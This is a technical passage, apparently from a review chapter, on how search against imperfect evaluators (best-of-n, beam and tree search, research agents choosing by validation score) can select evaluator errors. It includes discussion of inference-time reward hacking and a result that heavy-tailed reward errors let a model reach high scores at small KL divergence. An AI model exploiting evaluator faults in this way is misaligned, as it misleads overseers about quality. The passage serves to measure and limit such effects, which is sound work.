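In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use the inflation formula to derive a limit on the size of a search. They consider one selection step with *n* candidates, of which one is right and *n* − 1 are wrong. Each wrong candidate's quality is lower by a gap Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with spread σ.

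The right candidate's score is a single draw, so it carries no inflation. The best of the wrong candidates' scores is inflated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Setting that equal to Δ and solving for *n* gives the point where the best wrong score catches up with the right one on average:

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the paper's version of beam search, each of *k* partial answers gets *k* continuations, so each step compares $k^2$ candidates. The widest useful beam is therefore the square root of $\hat{n}$, rounded down.

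| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates | Limit on beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The limit rises steeply as the evaluator becomes more accurate. Cutting the error spread by a third, which moves Δ/σ from 2 to 3, raises the limit from about 8 candidates to about 91.

To test the idea, Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. In one condition, a process reward model scored the continuations. In the other, the score was each generator's own perplexity, so the search kept the continuations that were most predictable under that generator. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the subjects and three random seeds.

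| Generator | Evaluator | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen | process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama | process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral | process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

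At width 1 the search makes no selection, so the evaluator has no effect. At width 4, the process reward model added 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity as the evaluator instead, Qwen gained nothing, Llama lost 5.4 points, and Mistral lost 3.9.

The experiment is weaker support for the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ for either evaluator. They inferred from the results that perplexity has a limit of 1 and the process reward model a limit of at least 4, so the results could not have contradicted the formula. They also never reached the width at which the process reward model stops helping, because a single subject and seed at width 4 took about a week on one graphics processor. The losses under perplexity are also uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 (3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral) are large compared with the losses.

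They also examined individual failures on biology questions with Mistral and perplexity. In one, the search dropped the correct path for a wrong one that scored only 0.009 higher. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1, which suggests that the scores often barely separated them. Their analysis of 25 questions that the generator answered correctly alone but wrongly with search is less convincing. The wrong paths consistently scored higher than the right ones, and they take this as a sign that search had inverted the ranking. But a search that maximises a score will usually return a higher-scoring path than a single sample does, whether the path is right or wrong.

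### When a higher score comes with lower quality

Dalal and colleagues expect search to degrade performance beyond $\hat{n}$, though they also call this limit conservative and say search may keep helping past it. Their model does not imply a decline at that point. With Δ/σ = 2 and eight candidates, almost exactly at the limit, the right candidate still wins about 71% of the time, against 12.5% for a random pick. With 100 candidates, far past the limit, it wins about 32% of the time, against 1% for a random pick.

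The success rate falls here because the model assumes every extra candidate is wrong, but a real generator's extra samples include right answers too. Suppose a generator is right half the time, its samples are independent, and Δ/σ = 1, for which the limit is 2.6 candidates. The winner is then right about 86% of the time with 16 candidates and about 94% with 100.

A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the result, and that the decision itself may still be sound. In the earlier example with equal spreads, half the winning score was error, yet quality still rose from 1.25 to 2.3 as the search grew.

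The winner's position *u* gives a general test. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality of candidates at position *u* in the score order. The expected quality of the winner is then:

$$\text{quality}(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As *n* grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ moves towards the top of the score order. The winner's average position is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.94 for 16 candidates and 0.999 for 1,000. If candidates with higher scores are better on average throughout the score order, more search always improves the winner's average quality. This condition holds when the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, independent of quality, and have the same variance for every candidate. More search can lower the winner's average quality only if average quality drops somewhere near the top of the score order, which can happen in several ways.

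*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that if errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of candidates above a score threshold returns to the generator's ordinary average as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost always results from an extreme error, so it carries no information about quality. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

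Suppose an evaluator scores candidates perfectly, except that it adds an enormous error of random size to one score in 1,000. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected quality of the top-scoring candidate is 1.74 with 16 candidates and 2.27 with 100. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one faulty score, and expected quality drops to roughly 1.2. With 10,000, it is almost zero, the same as for an answer picked at random.

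Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard in training, which is to penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It only has to produce outputs with extreme scores slightly more often than before, and the quality of its outputs need not improve.

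The reward models' scores seemed to have light tails. The researchers used two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A language model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the chat samples reveal little about faults rarer than about one in 16,000, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

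**Errors larger for some candidates than others.** Kwa and colleagues also give an example with no bias and no heavy tails. Quality is normal with a spread of 1. The evaluator adds a normal error with a spread of 2 to candidates of quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. Average quality is 0.74 among candidates that score at least 1, but only 0.32 among those that score at least 4, because middling candidates with lucky errors are far more common than candidates of quality 4 or more. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The formula actually gives a limit of 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, because candidates near that edge need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. Their main point stands, since selecting for higher scores never raises average quality above a fixed ceiling.

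Training can produce errors that favour bad candidates, as Gao and colleagues describe. If longer answers were always better in the training data, an evaluator may learn to reward length. A large search then finds answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps or does harm. Unlike independent errors, these can push quality below what the generator would achieve without search. They are also the most likely explanation for the accuracy losses when perplexity is the score, if those losses are real. Selecting by a score unrelated to quality would be the same as choosing at random, which would leave accuracy roughly unchanged. A fall in accuracy means that wrong continuations tended to get better scores than right ones, which is plausible when the score rewards fluent, predictable text.

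Gao and colleagues did observe quality falling as search grew, in the experiments that the next section covers. They point out that independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, and they attribute it mainly to evaluators scoring candidates unlike their training data. Kwa and colleagues, who found light-tailed errors in the reward models they tested, likewise think the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality. They acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

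### Whether quality can turn more than once

An overseer who sees quality peak and then fall would like to know whether it could recover later, and one who sees steady improvement would like to know whether it will last. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem on this. It concerns a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*, and concludes that true quality has at most one turning point as the search grows. That leaves four patterns:

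- quality rises throughout;
- quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- quality falls throughout.

They state the theorem for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, and that is too broad. Consider an evaluator with two groups of bad answers, one between the 50th and 70th percentiles of score and the other in the top 0.1%. All other answers are good. The chance that best-of-*n* returns a good answer is:

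$$1 - \left(0.7^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n\right)$$

Quality is 79.9% for one candidate, falls to 75.8% for two, rises to 98.1% for 17 and falls again to 36.8% for 1,000. An overseer who relied on the theorem and saw the early dip and recovery would conclude that the system was in the third pattern and expect further search to be safe.

The conclusion does hold under a stronger condition, that average quality $q(u)$ itself has at most one turning point along the score order. This is a reasonable assumption for an evaluator that is broadly accurate and fails only at the very top, but less so for one with several separate faults, such as overrating long answers and overrating a rare formatting trick. With such an evaluator, good results at 100 candidates are weak evidence of good results at 10,000.

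### Searching deeper instead of wider

The calculations so far describe a single choice, either among finished answers or at one step. Beam search and tree search use the evaluator at many steps, so they can select heavily even when *n* is small. If a search keeps the best of *n* continuations at each of *m* steps, its total KL can reach *m* times the best-of-*n* figure. Choosing among four continuations contributes at most 0.64 nats, so ten such choices contribute at most 6.4. That limit is higher than the figure for best-of-1,000, although the generator writes only as much text as four complete answers. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL with *n* about ten times smaller.

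Researchers have known since the 1980s that looking further ahead in a game can lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trace the finding to work by Beal in 1980, Nau in 1982 and Pearl in 1983. All three studied minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the move with the best value for them. In certain artificial board games, deeper minimax searches chose worse moves than shallow ones.

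Suppose an evaluator labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Take a lost position with 30 legal moves, all of which lose. Evaluating the position directly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Looking one move ahead gives the right answer only if the evaluator labels all 30 resulting positions correctly, which happens about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, at least one losing move looks like a win, so the program judges the position won. Search has the opposite effect on positions with several winning moves, where one correct label is enough. Whether it helps overall depends on the game.

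In 2010, Nau and colleagues reviewed the competing explanations and identified three conditions that favour the pathology:

- **Many moves per position.** Each extra move is another chance for a misleading value, as in the calculation above.
- **Little similarity between neighbouring positions.** Where similarity is high, a winning position usually has many winning moves, so a single misjudgement rarely changes the result.
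- **A coarse evaluator.** If the evaluator produces only a few distinct values, many moves tie and the search cannot separate a clear advantage from a slight one.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They built artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move gives up the win with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, every winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win.

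They proved that at this rate, the tree search rule UCT can get worse with more search even when its evaluator is perfect. The cause is the averaging of values back up the tree. Their equations imply that the difference in the share of won positions beneath a good move and a bad one shrinks by a factor of *k* at each level, where

$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

with γ the critical rate and *b* the number of moves per position. With γ = 1 and two moves per position, *k* is one half, so ten levels down the difference is about one part in a thousand. A search that spreads its visits evenly over a deep tree ends up averaging nearly identical numbers for both moves. No evaluator error is involved.

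The proof requires an extremely high exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 positions, but in experiments the pathology appeared at much lower settings. The experiments used 500 games for each combination of settings, with searches of 10 to 100,000 positions and evaluator scores drawn from Stockfish's real score distribution. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration. At 0.5, it almost vanished. The evaluator scores were finely graded, so the pathology evidently does not require a coarse evaluator.

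Chess mostly avoids this pathology. Nau and colleagues found it in some parts of chess but did not find it widespread in real games, and in the Leela experiments described earlier, success on puzzles rose steadily as the search grew. The usual explanation is that neighbouring chess positions tend to have similar values, but Nguyen and Ramanujan's measurements complicate this. Using deep Stockfish searches as the reference, they found critical rates above 0.9 in about 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Their artificial games keep the rate constant, whereas a real game moves between positions with low and high rates. A good policy network probably also helps by concentrating the search on a few plausible moves.

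It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Researchers have found lookahead pathology in problems without an opponent, such as path-finding. A long proof in which any wrong step ruins the result resembles a game with a high critical rate, and a language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test real applications, but they recommend plotting the quality of a tree search's decisions against its search budget before deploying it widely.

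## Measuring where more search stops helping

Measuring how a search behaves is usually easier than calculating it in advance, because the calculation requires facts that an overseer rarely has, such as how the evaluator's errors are spread among its highest scores. A tester keeps the generator and evaluator fixed, raises the amount of search, and plots the returned answers' scores from both the evaluator and a reference judge that the search never uses. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) does this for image search, plotting the reward that guided the search beside an independent score based on questions about the picture. Once the reference judge's score stops rising, more search no longer helps.

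### Running the test

For best-of-*n*, one large pool of candidates per task is enough to draw the whole curve:

1. Choose a few hundred tasks like those the system will face.
2. Generate *N* candidates for each task, say 1,000, with the settings used in deployment.
3. Score every candidate with both the evaluator and the reference judge.
4. For each *n*, calculate the average quality of the winner when *n* candidates are drawn at random from the pool.

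The last step needs no actual drawing. Sort the pool by the evaluator's score, lowest first, and let $Q_i$ be the reference judge's score for the candidate in place *i*. Then:

$$\text{quality}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, Q_i$$

The fraction is the probability that candidate *i* is in the draw and that the other *n* − 1 candidates drawn all rank below it. The curve is unreliable at large *n*, because the pool's top scorer is in the draw with probability *n*/*N*. At *n* = 500 with a pool of 1,000, one candidate per task gets half the weight. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest *n* of interest.

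If the reference judge is a person, scoring whole pools is too much work, so the tester can submit only the winners at a few budgets. With 200 tasks and five budgets, that takes at most 1,000 judgments. The tester has to rerun beam search and tree search at each budget because their saved candidates cannot be reused.

Two more curves make the result much easier to interpret. One is coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of the *n* candidates is right. The other is the accuracy of a method that ignores the evaluator, such as a majority vote among the same candidates.

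### What makes a reference judge acceptable

The reference judge must not also be used to choose the answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's standard unit tests. They then graded the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests, and those written by weaker models failed more often. If they had used the standard tests for both selection and grading, every selected program would have counted as correct.

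The judge must also be more accurate than the evaluator, especially on the candidates that the search selects. Suppose it passes a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *q*, the measured accuracy is:

$$\text{measured} = f + (t - f)\,q$$

As long as *t* and *f* stay constant, this compresses the curve but leaves its peak at the same budget. The danger is that *f* rises with the search, because the wrong answers that fool the evaluator fool the judge too. In this invented example, the judge passes 95% of right answers throughout:

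| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Measured, if the judge always passes 10% of wrong answers | 78% | 61% |
| Measured, if that share rises from 10% to 60% | 78% | 81% |

In the last row, a loss of 20 points looks like a small gain. Language models often share errors of this kind. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers on a set of competition problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. When a system's evaluator is a language model, a second language model is therefore a weak reference judge unless the tester has checked its judgments of the selected answers against people or an answer key.

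Even a check against an answer key will accept a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) found such solutions across various models and search methods, and sampling more solutions did not significantly reduce their frequency. An overseer who needs sound reasoning should have people read a sample of the solutions the search selects.

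### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues introduced this kind of measurement for language models in 2022. They wanted to know how far a search can optimize against a reward model before people stop preferring the results, but the experiment needed far more human judgments than they could afford. They therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model.

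The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written in response to ordinary instructions, and the researchers trained evaluators of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these choices. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator then produced answers, and each evaluator chose among them. Because the gold model defined the truth, its score for a chosen answer was exact and took very few resources to obtain. The researchers scaled the gold scores so that the generator's average answer scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

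As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the evaluator's score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the gold scores for best-of-*n*:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the decline sets in. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

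| *n* | *d* | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality would return to zero only at about 24 million candidates. The decline is slow because *d* grows slowly with *n*. A tester who stopped at 1,000 candidates would see a drop of 0.05 standard deviations and could easily take it for noise.

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000 candidates, where it held. This was a real prediction, but a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because multiplying the number of candidates by 60 increases *d* by only 30%.

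For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It probably fails for very small $d$, where its slope is infinite. When the gold score was plotted against the evaluator's score instead of $d$, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

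Larger evaluators did better. For best-of-*n*, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the evaluator's size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, and only β fell as the evaluator grew. Within this setup, a developer could therefore estimate, before training a larger evaluator, how much quality it would add.

More training data also helped, but evaluators of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the data improved the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same data did not improve it.

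The generator's size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from the search than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that a stronger generator leaves the safe amount of search unchanged.

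The design makes the experiment less realistic. The gold model and the evaluators shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. The experiment also measures only the decline caused by errors in imitating the gold model's labels, and leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. An evaluator that matched the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimization here, even if both gave higher scores to answers that only looked good.

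### Tests with other judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) repeated the measurement without a gold model that had also trained the evaluator. It studied training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers won. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve, and an overseer should be cautious about using either formula far beyond the tested range.

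Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 publicly available reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers to each. They used two reference judges, the answer key and the reward model that had chosen best among 64 answers. To reduce each pair of curves to one number, they fitted the best-of-*n* formula to both and calculated:

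$$\gamma = \frac{\text{area between the two curves}}{\text{area under the reference judge's curve}}$$

A value of 0 means the evaluator's and the reference judge's scores agree at every budget. In the invented example above, if the evaluator's score equals *d*, γ is 0.68 for searches of up to 1,000 candidates.

Reward models with a low γ gave better results in use. The correlation between γ and best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is partly to be expected, since both depend on which answers the reward model picks there. It is more informative that γ also tracked accuracy on Chinese college entrance problems and after reinforcement learning, where it explained over 70% of the variation between reward models. But measuring γ took more than 500,000 evaluations for each reward model.

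### Guided search against plain sampling

In beam search, one early mistake by the evaluator can remove every right answer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared guided beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete answers independently and discards none. They tested two 7-billion-parameter generators (Mistral and DeepSeekMath) on school and competition problems, using value models and process reward models as evaluators.

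With few samples, guided search did better than repeated sampling because it used them on promising openings. Its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually it fell behind. It fell further behind on harder problems and on problems unlike the evaluator's training data.

The researchers also examined the failed searches and traced failures to selection. The evaluator ranked wrong partial answers above valid ones, so the search deleted every path that could have succeeded. A better generator would not have helped much in those cases.

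Joo and Klabjan analyse this failure mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026). They call a partial answer viable if some continuation still leads to the right result. A search that keeps only one partial answer fails as soon as one non-viable candidate outscores all the viable ones. A search that keeps *w* fails only when *w* non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones at the same step, so a wider beam reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The risk also accumulates over steps. If each step had a 3% chance of deleting the last viable path, 46% of searches would lose it within 20 steps.

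However, Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the final answers is right, and this favours repeated sampling. Suppose each sampled answer is independently right 10% of the time. The coverage of 32 samples is then about 97%. If guided search ends with only right answers on 70% of problems and only wrong ones on the rest, its coverage is 27 points lower. But a deployed system has to return one answer, and without a good way to choose, repeated sampling would be right 10% of the time and guided search 70%.

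Experiments that score the single returned answer have more mixed results. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and raised the beam width and the number of continuations together, from 1 to 8. Beam search remained competitive on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. On two benchmarks unlike the evaluator's training data, it got worse with more search, starting at a setting of about 5 for olympiad problems and about 3 for science questions. Sampling-based methods were more stable. The decline supports the finding about unfamiliar problems without relying on coverage, and it agrees in direction with the limit on candidate pools calculated earlier.

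*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi) found no statistically significant improvement from guided tree search over best-of-*n*. The test used only 23 problems, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The journal version of the beam search study, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), narrows the claim in its title from guided search in general to beam search. The narrower claim is safer because neither tree search nor best-of-*n* permanently deletes partial answers.

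One response is to make the evaluator estimate its own uncertainty. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports better coverage from this, but *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* found that similar models did well on held-out data and still made some searches worse as the budget grew. Even when an evaluator does well on held-out data, search performance therefore still has to be measured across a range of budgets.

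### Rare wrong answers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, examined why best-of-*n* selection gets harder as *n* grows. On 500 competition problems, they counted how often the system switched from a right answer to a wrong one when *n* increased. These switches became more common as *n* rose, and were more common with reward models than with majority voting.

They then took the highest-scoring wrong answer to each problem and counted how many samples gave the same answer. For most problems, fewer than five did. They attribute this to the limited set of right and wrong pairs that reward models learn from. A large sample contains unusual errors missing from those pairs, and the reward model sometimes overrates one. A majority vote doesn't select such an answer because few samples give it.

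The count alone is not conclusive. If 20 wrong samples contain 15 different answers, the highest scorer will probably be a rare answer even if the scores are random. The count should be compared with the share of rare answers among all the wrong samples. A second experiment gives better support, in which the researchers kept the number of samples the same but raised the generator's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied. Best-of-*n* accuracy fell steadily. Coverage stayed about the same except at high temperatures, so the right answers were still among the samples, but the reward model had become worse at finding them.

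With 32 samples, best-of-*n* did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. Most samples for an easy problem agree on the right answer, so a reward model that picks a different one makes the result worse. On hard problems the majority is often wrong, and a reward model can improve the result by scoring a correct minority answer highest.

In the main comparison, results depended substantially on the choice of generator and evaluator. With Llama-3.1-8B on the competition problems, best-of-*n* was right 47% of the time with an outcome reward model and 62% with a process reward model, compared with 57% for majority voting and 56% for beam search. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, beam search reached 73% and beat every version of best-of-*n*, so guided search can also perform better when methods are scored on the answer they return.

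### Overfitting in image search

Overfitting to one evaluator is easy to see in image generation, because several models can score different aspects of the same picture. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) ran beam search on 200 text prompts with a 2-billion-parameter image generator. One evaluator scored visual appeal, another (CLIPScore) scored how well the picture matched the prompt, and a third (ImageReward) predicted human preference. The table gives the average scores after searching 390 images per prompt.

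| Score that guided the search | Visual appeal | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Visual appeal | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |

Searching for visual appeal produced more attractive pictures that matched their prompts less well, and searching for a match with the prompt had the opposite effect. Only the search guided by ImageReward raised all three scores. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) had also found that different evaluators bias image search in different ways.

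None of these three scores directly measures target quality, so a fall in CLIPScore might only reflect a disagreement between two imperfect models. A separate benchmark of prompts about colours, shapes and positions helps to show whether the images actually match the prompt less well. Choosing the most visually appealing of 195 images lowered the score for spatial relations from 0.26 to 0.23 and for texture from 0.61 to 0.58, so selecting for appearance did make images match the prompt less well. Choosing by ImageReward brought a real improvement, raising the score for shapes from 0.47 to 0.62.

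### The case for using an evaluator

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) give the strongest argument against responding to these failures by avoiding learned evaluators and training the generator to solve problems unaided. They compare methods that use some check on correctness, in training or in search, with methods that only train a generator to copy successful solutions.

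Their proof concerns a generator that may write up to *H* tokens and a training set of *n* examples (*n* is not the number of candidates here). Some successful solutions go straight to the answer, and others take pages to reach it. A model that copies them isn't told which were efficient, and in the worst case its shortfall shrinks only as $H/\sqrt{n}$. A model trained against a learned check has a shortfall of at most about $H/n$. If the training data grows in proportion to *H*, the first shortfall grows as $\sqrt{H}$ and the second stays roughly constant.

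The result holds only if the generator's solutions vary widely in how efficiently they reach the answer and a reasonable share of them are clearly better than its average. Setlur and colleagues found that the Llama models they tested met both conditions.

On competition problems, best-of-*n* with a trained evaluator used about one eighth of the test-time computation that copying needed to reach the same accuracy. In another comparison, it needed about one sixth of the training data. The exception, consistent with the theory, was problems where the generator's solutions varied little. Copying was 2.1 points more accurate on those, while best-of-*n* led by 4.7 points on the problems where solutions varied most.

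*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) supports the same conclusion for agents that search the web. Adding a model to check the agents' answers raised accuracy faster than giving the agents more computation.

This evidence is compatible with the failures of guided search. Setlur and colleagues compare using an evaluator with copying solutions, whereas Yu and colleagues compare it with keeping every sample. Setlur and colleagues also ran small searches. Their test against s1, a model trained by copying another model's reasoning, allowed at most 8 answers on one benchmark and 16 on the other, too few to show much overoptimization. They saw signs of it in a simpler artificial task, where the system trained against an evaluator fell behind at the longest token budgets. They attribute this to declining evaluator accuracy and found that more evaluator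 training data helped. An evaluator can therefore be useful and still do harm beyond some budget.

### Reading the curve

If the reference judge's score rises across the budgets tested, that supports using those budgets but is weak evidence about larger ones, because an evaluator with several separate faults can make the curve change direction more than once. The evaluator's score will normally rise faster than the reference judge's, because the evaluator overestimates the winning candidate by more as the number of candidates grows. A widening gap is therefore no reason to stop while the reference judge's score is still rising, but it does mean nobody should report the evaluator's score as a measure of quality.

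When more search stops improving results, the coverage curve helps locate the cause. If coverage has flattened too, the generator has stopped solving problems it hadn't already solved. In Iyengar's example, a generator solved 27% of 128 competition problems on an average attempt. Had all the problems been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the generator almost never solved 44 of the problems.

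If coverage keeps rising, the evaluator (or the reference judge) is the likelier limit. For an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, with the system returning a random accepted answer, Iyengar proves that the chance of success on a given problem is:

$$\text{success}(n) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

Here *s* is the chance that the evaluator accepts a sample, and *a* is the chance that the sample is both right and accepted. As the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Success rises from 27% with one sample to 58% with four and 66% with 16, then levels off. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, is 99.7% at 16 samples. More samples can't help this system, but a stricter or more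 accurate evaluator could.

If accuracy falls as the search budget grows, the extra candidates the evaluator prefers are worse than the ones they replace. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check that the fall is larger than chance would produce. On 500 tasks, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and comparing the same tasks at both budgets usually measures the change more precisely. The tester should also score easy and hard tasks separately, because a flat average can result from a loss on easy tasks and a gain on hard ones.

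The curve can also turn down when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1, subtracted various amounts for an incorrect one that passed the tests, and scored a failure to find any passing program as 0. If 80% of passing programs are correct and each incorrect one scores −4, the average score of a passing program is zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and the programs that eventually pass are more often wrong. In their experiments the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though they treated computation as free, and for some weak models it was zero.

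The budget with the highest measured score was picked from several noisy estimates, so its score is probably too high. To correct for this, a tester can choose the budget on half of the tasks and measure its quality on the other half. If a smaller budget does about as well on the second half, it is the better choice, because it uses less compute and gives the search fewer chances to find the evaluator's errors.

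## Checking research agents that search against a score

A search can select errors even without a learned evaluator. Research agents, which are language models that write and revise machine-learning code, usually keep the program that scores best on a validation set (examples not used in training). Systems that look for mathematical constructions rely on scores from a checker program. Both scores are ordinary measurements, and both can mislead a search.

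### What choosing by validation score costs

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studies agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions in which entrants win medals for accurate predictions. The agent has 24 hours to draft, debug and improve candidate programs, each of which trains a model and calculates its own validation score by five-fold cross-validation. The program divides the training data into five parts, trains on four and scores the model on the fifth, holding out each part in turn, then averages the five scores. The agent submits the program with the highest validation score.

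To measure how errors in this score affected the agent's performance, the researchers ran an oracle test, replacing the validation score with the competition's test score at one or both stages.

| Score that guides the search | Score that picks the submission | Gain in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validation | (standard practice) |
| Validation | Test | 9 to 13 points |
| Test | Test | 9.4 points (tree search), 12.4 (evolutionary search), 15 and 16.6 (two greedy agents) |

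Changing only the final choice of program recovered the whole loss for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents, which always work on the current best program. In most cases, then, the agent had already written a better program but submitted a different one.

A realistic method could probably recover less than the 9 to 13 points. The oracle chose the program using the same test score that determined the medal, so the optimizer's curse inflates its medal rate too.

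One greedy agent also showed overoptimization over time. Its medal rate based on validation scores kept rising for 24 hours, while its real medal rate levelled off and then slipped slightly. Toledo and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the agent had tuned its programs to the validation data.

### Noise, faulty scores or overfitting

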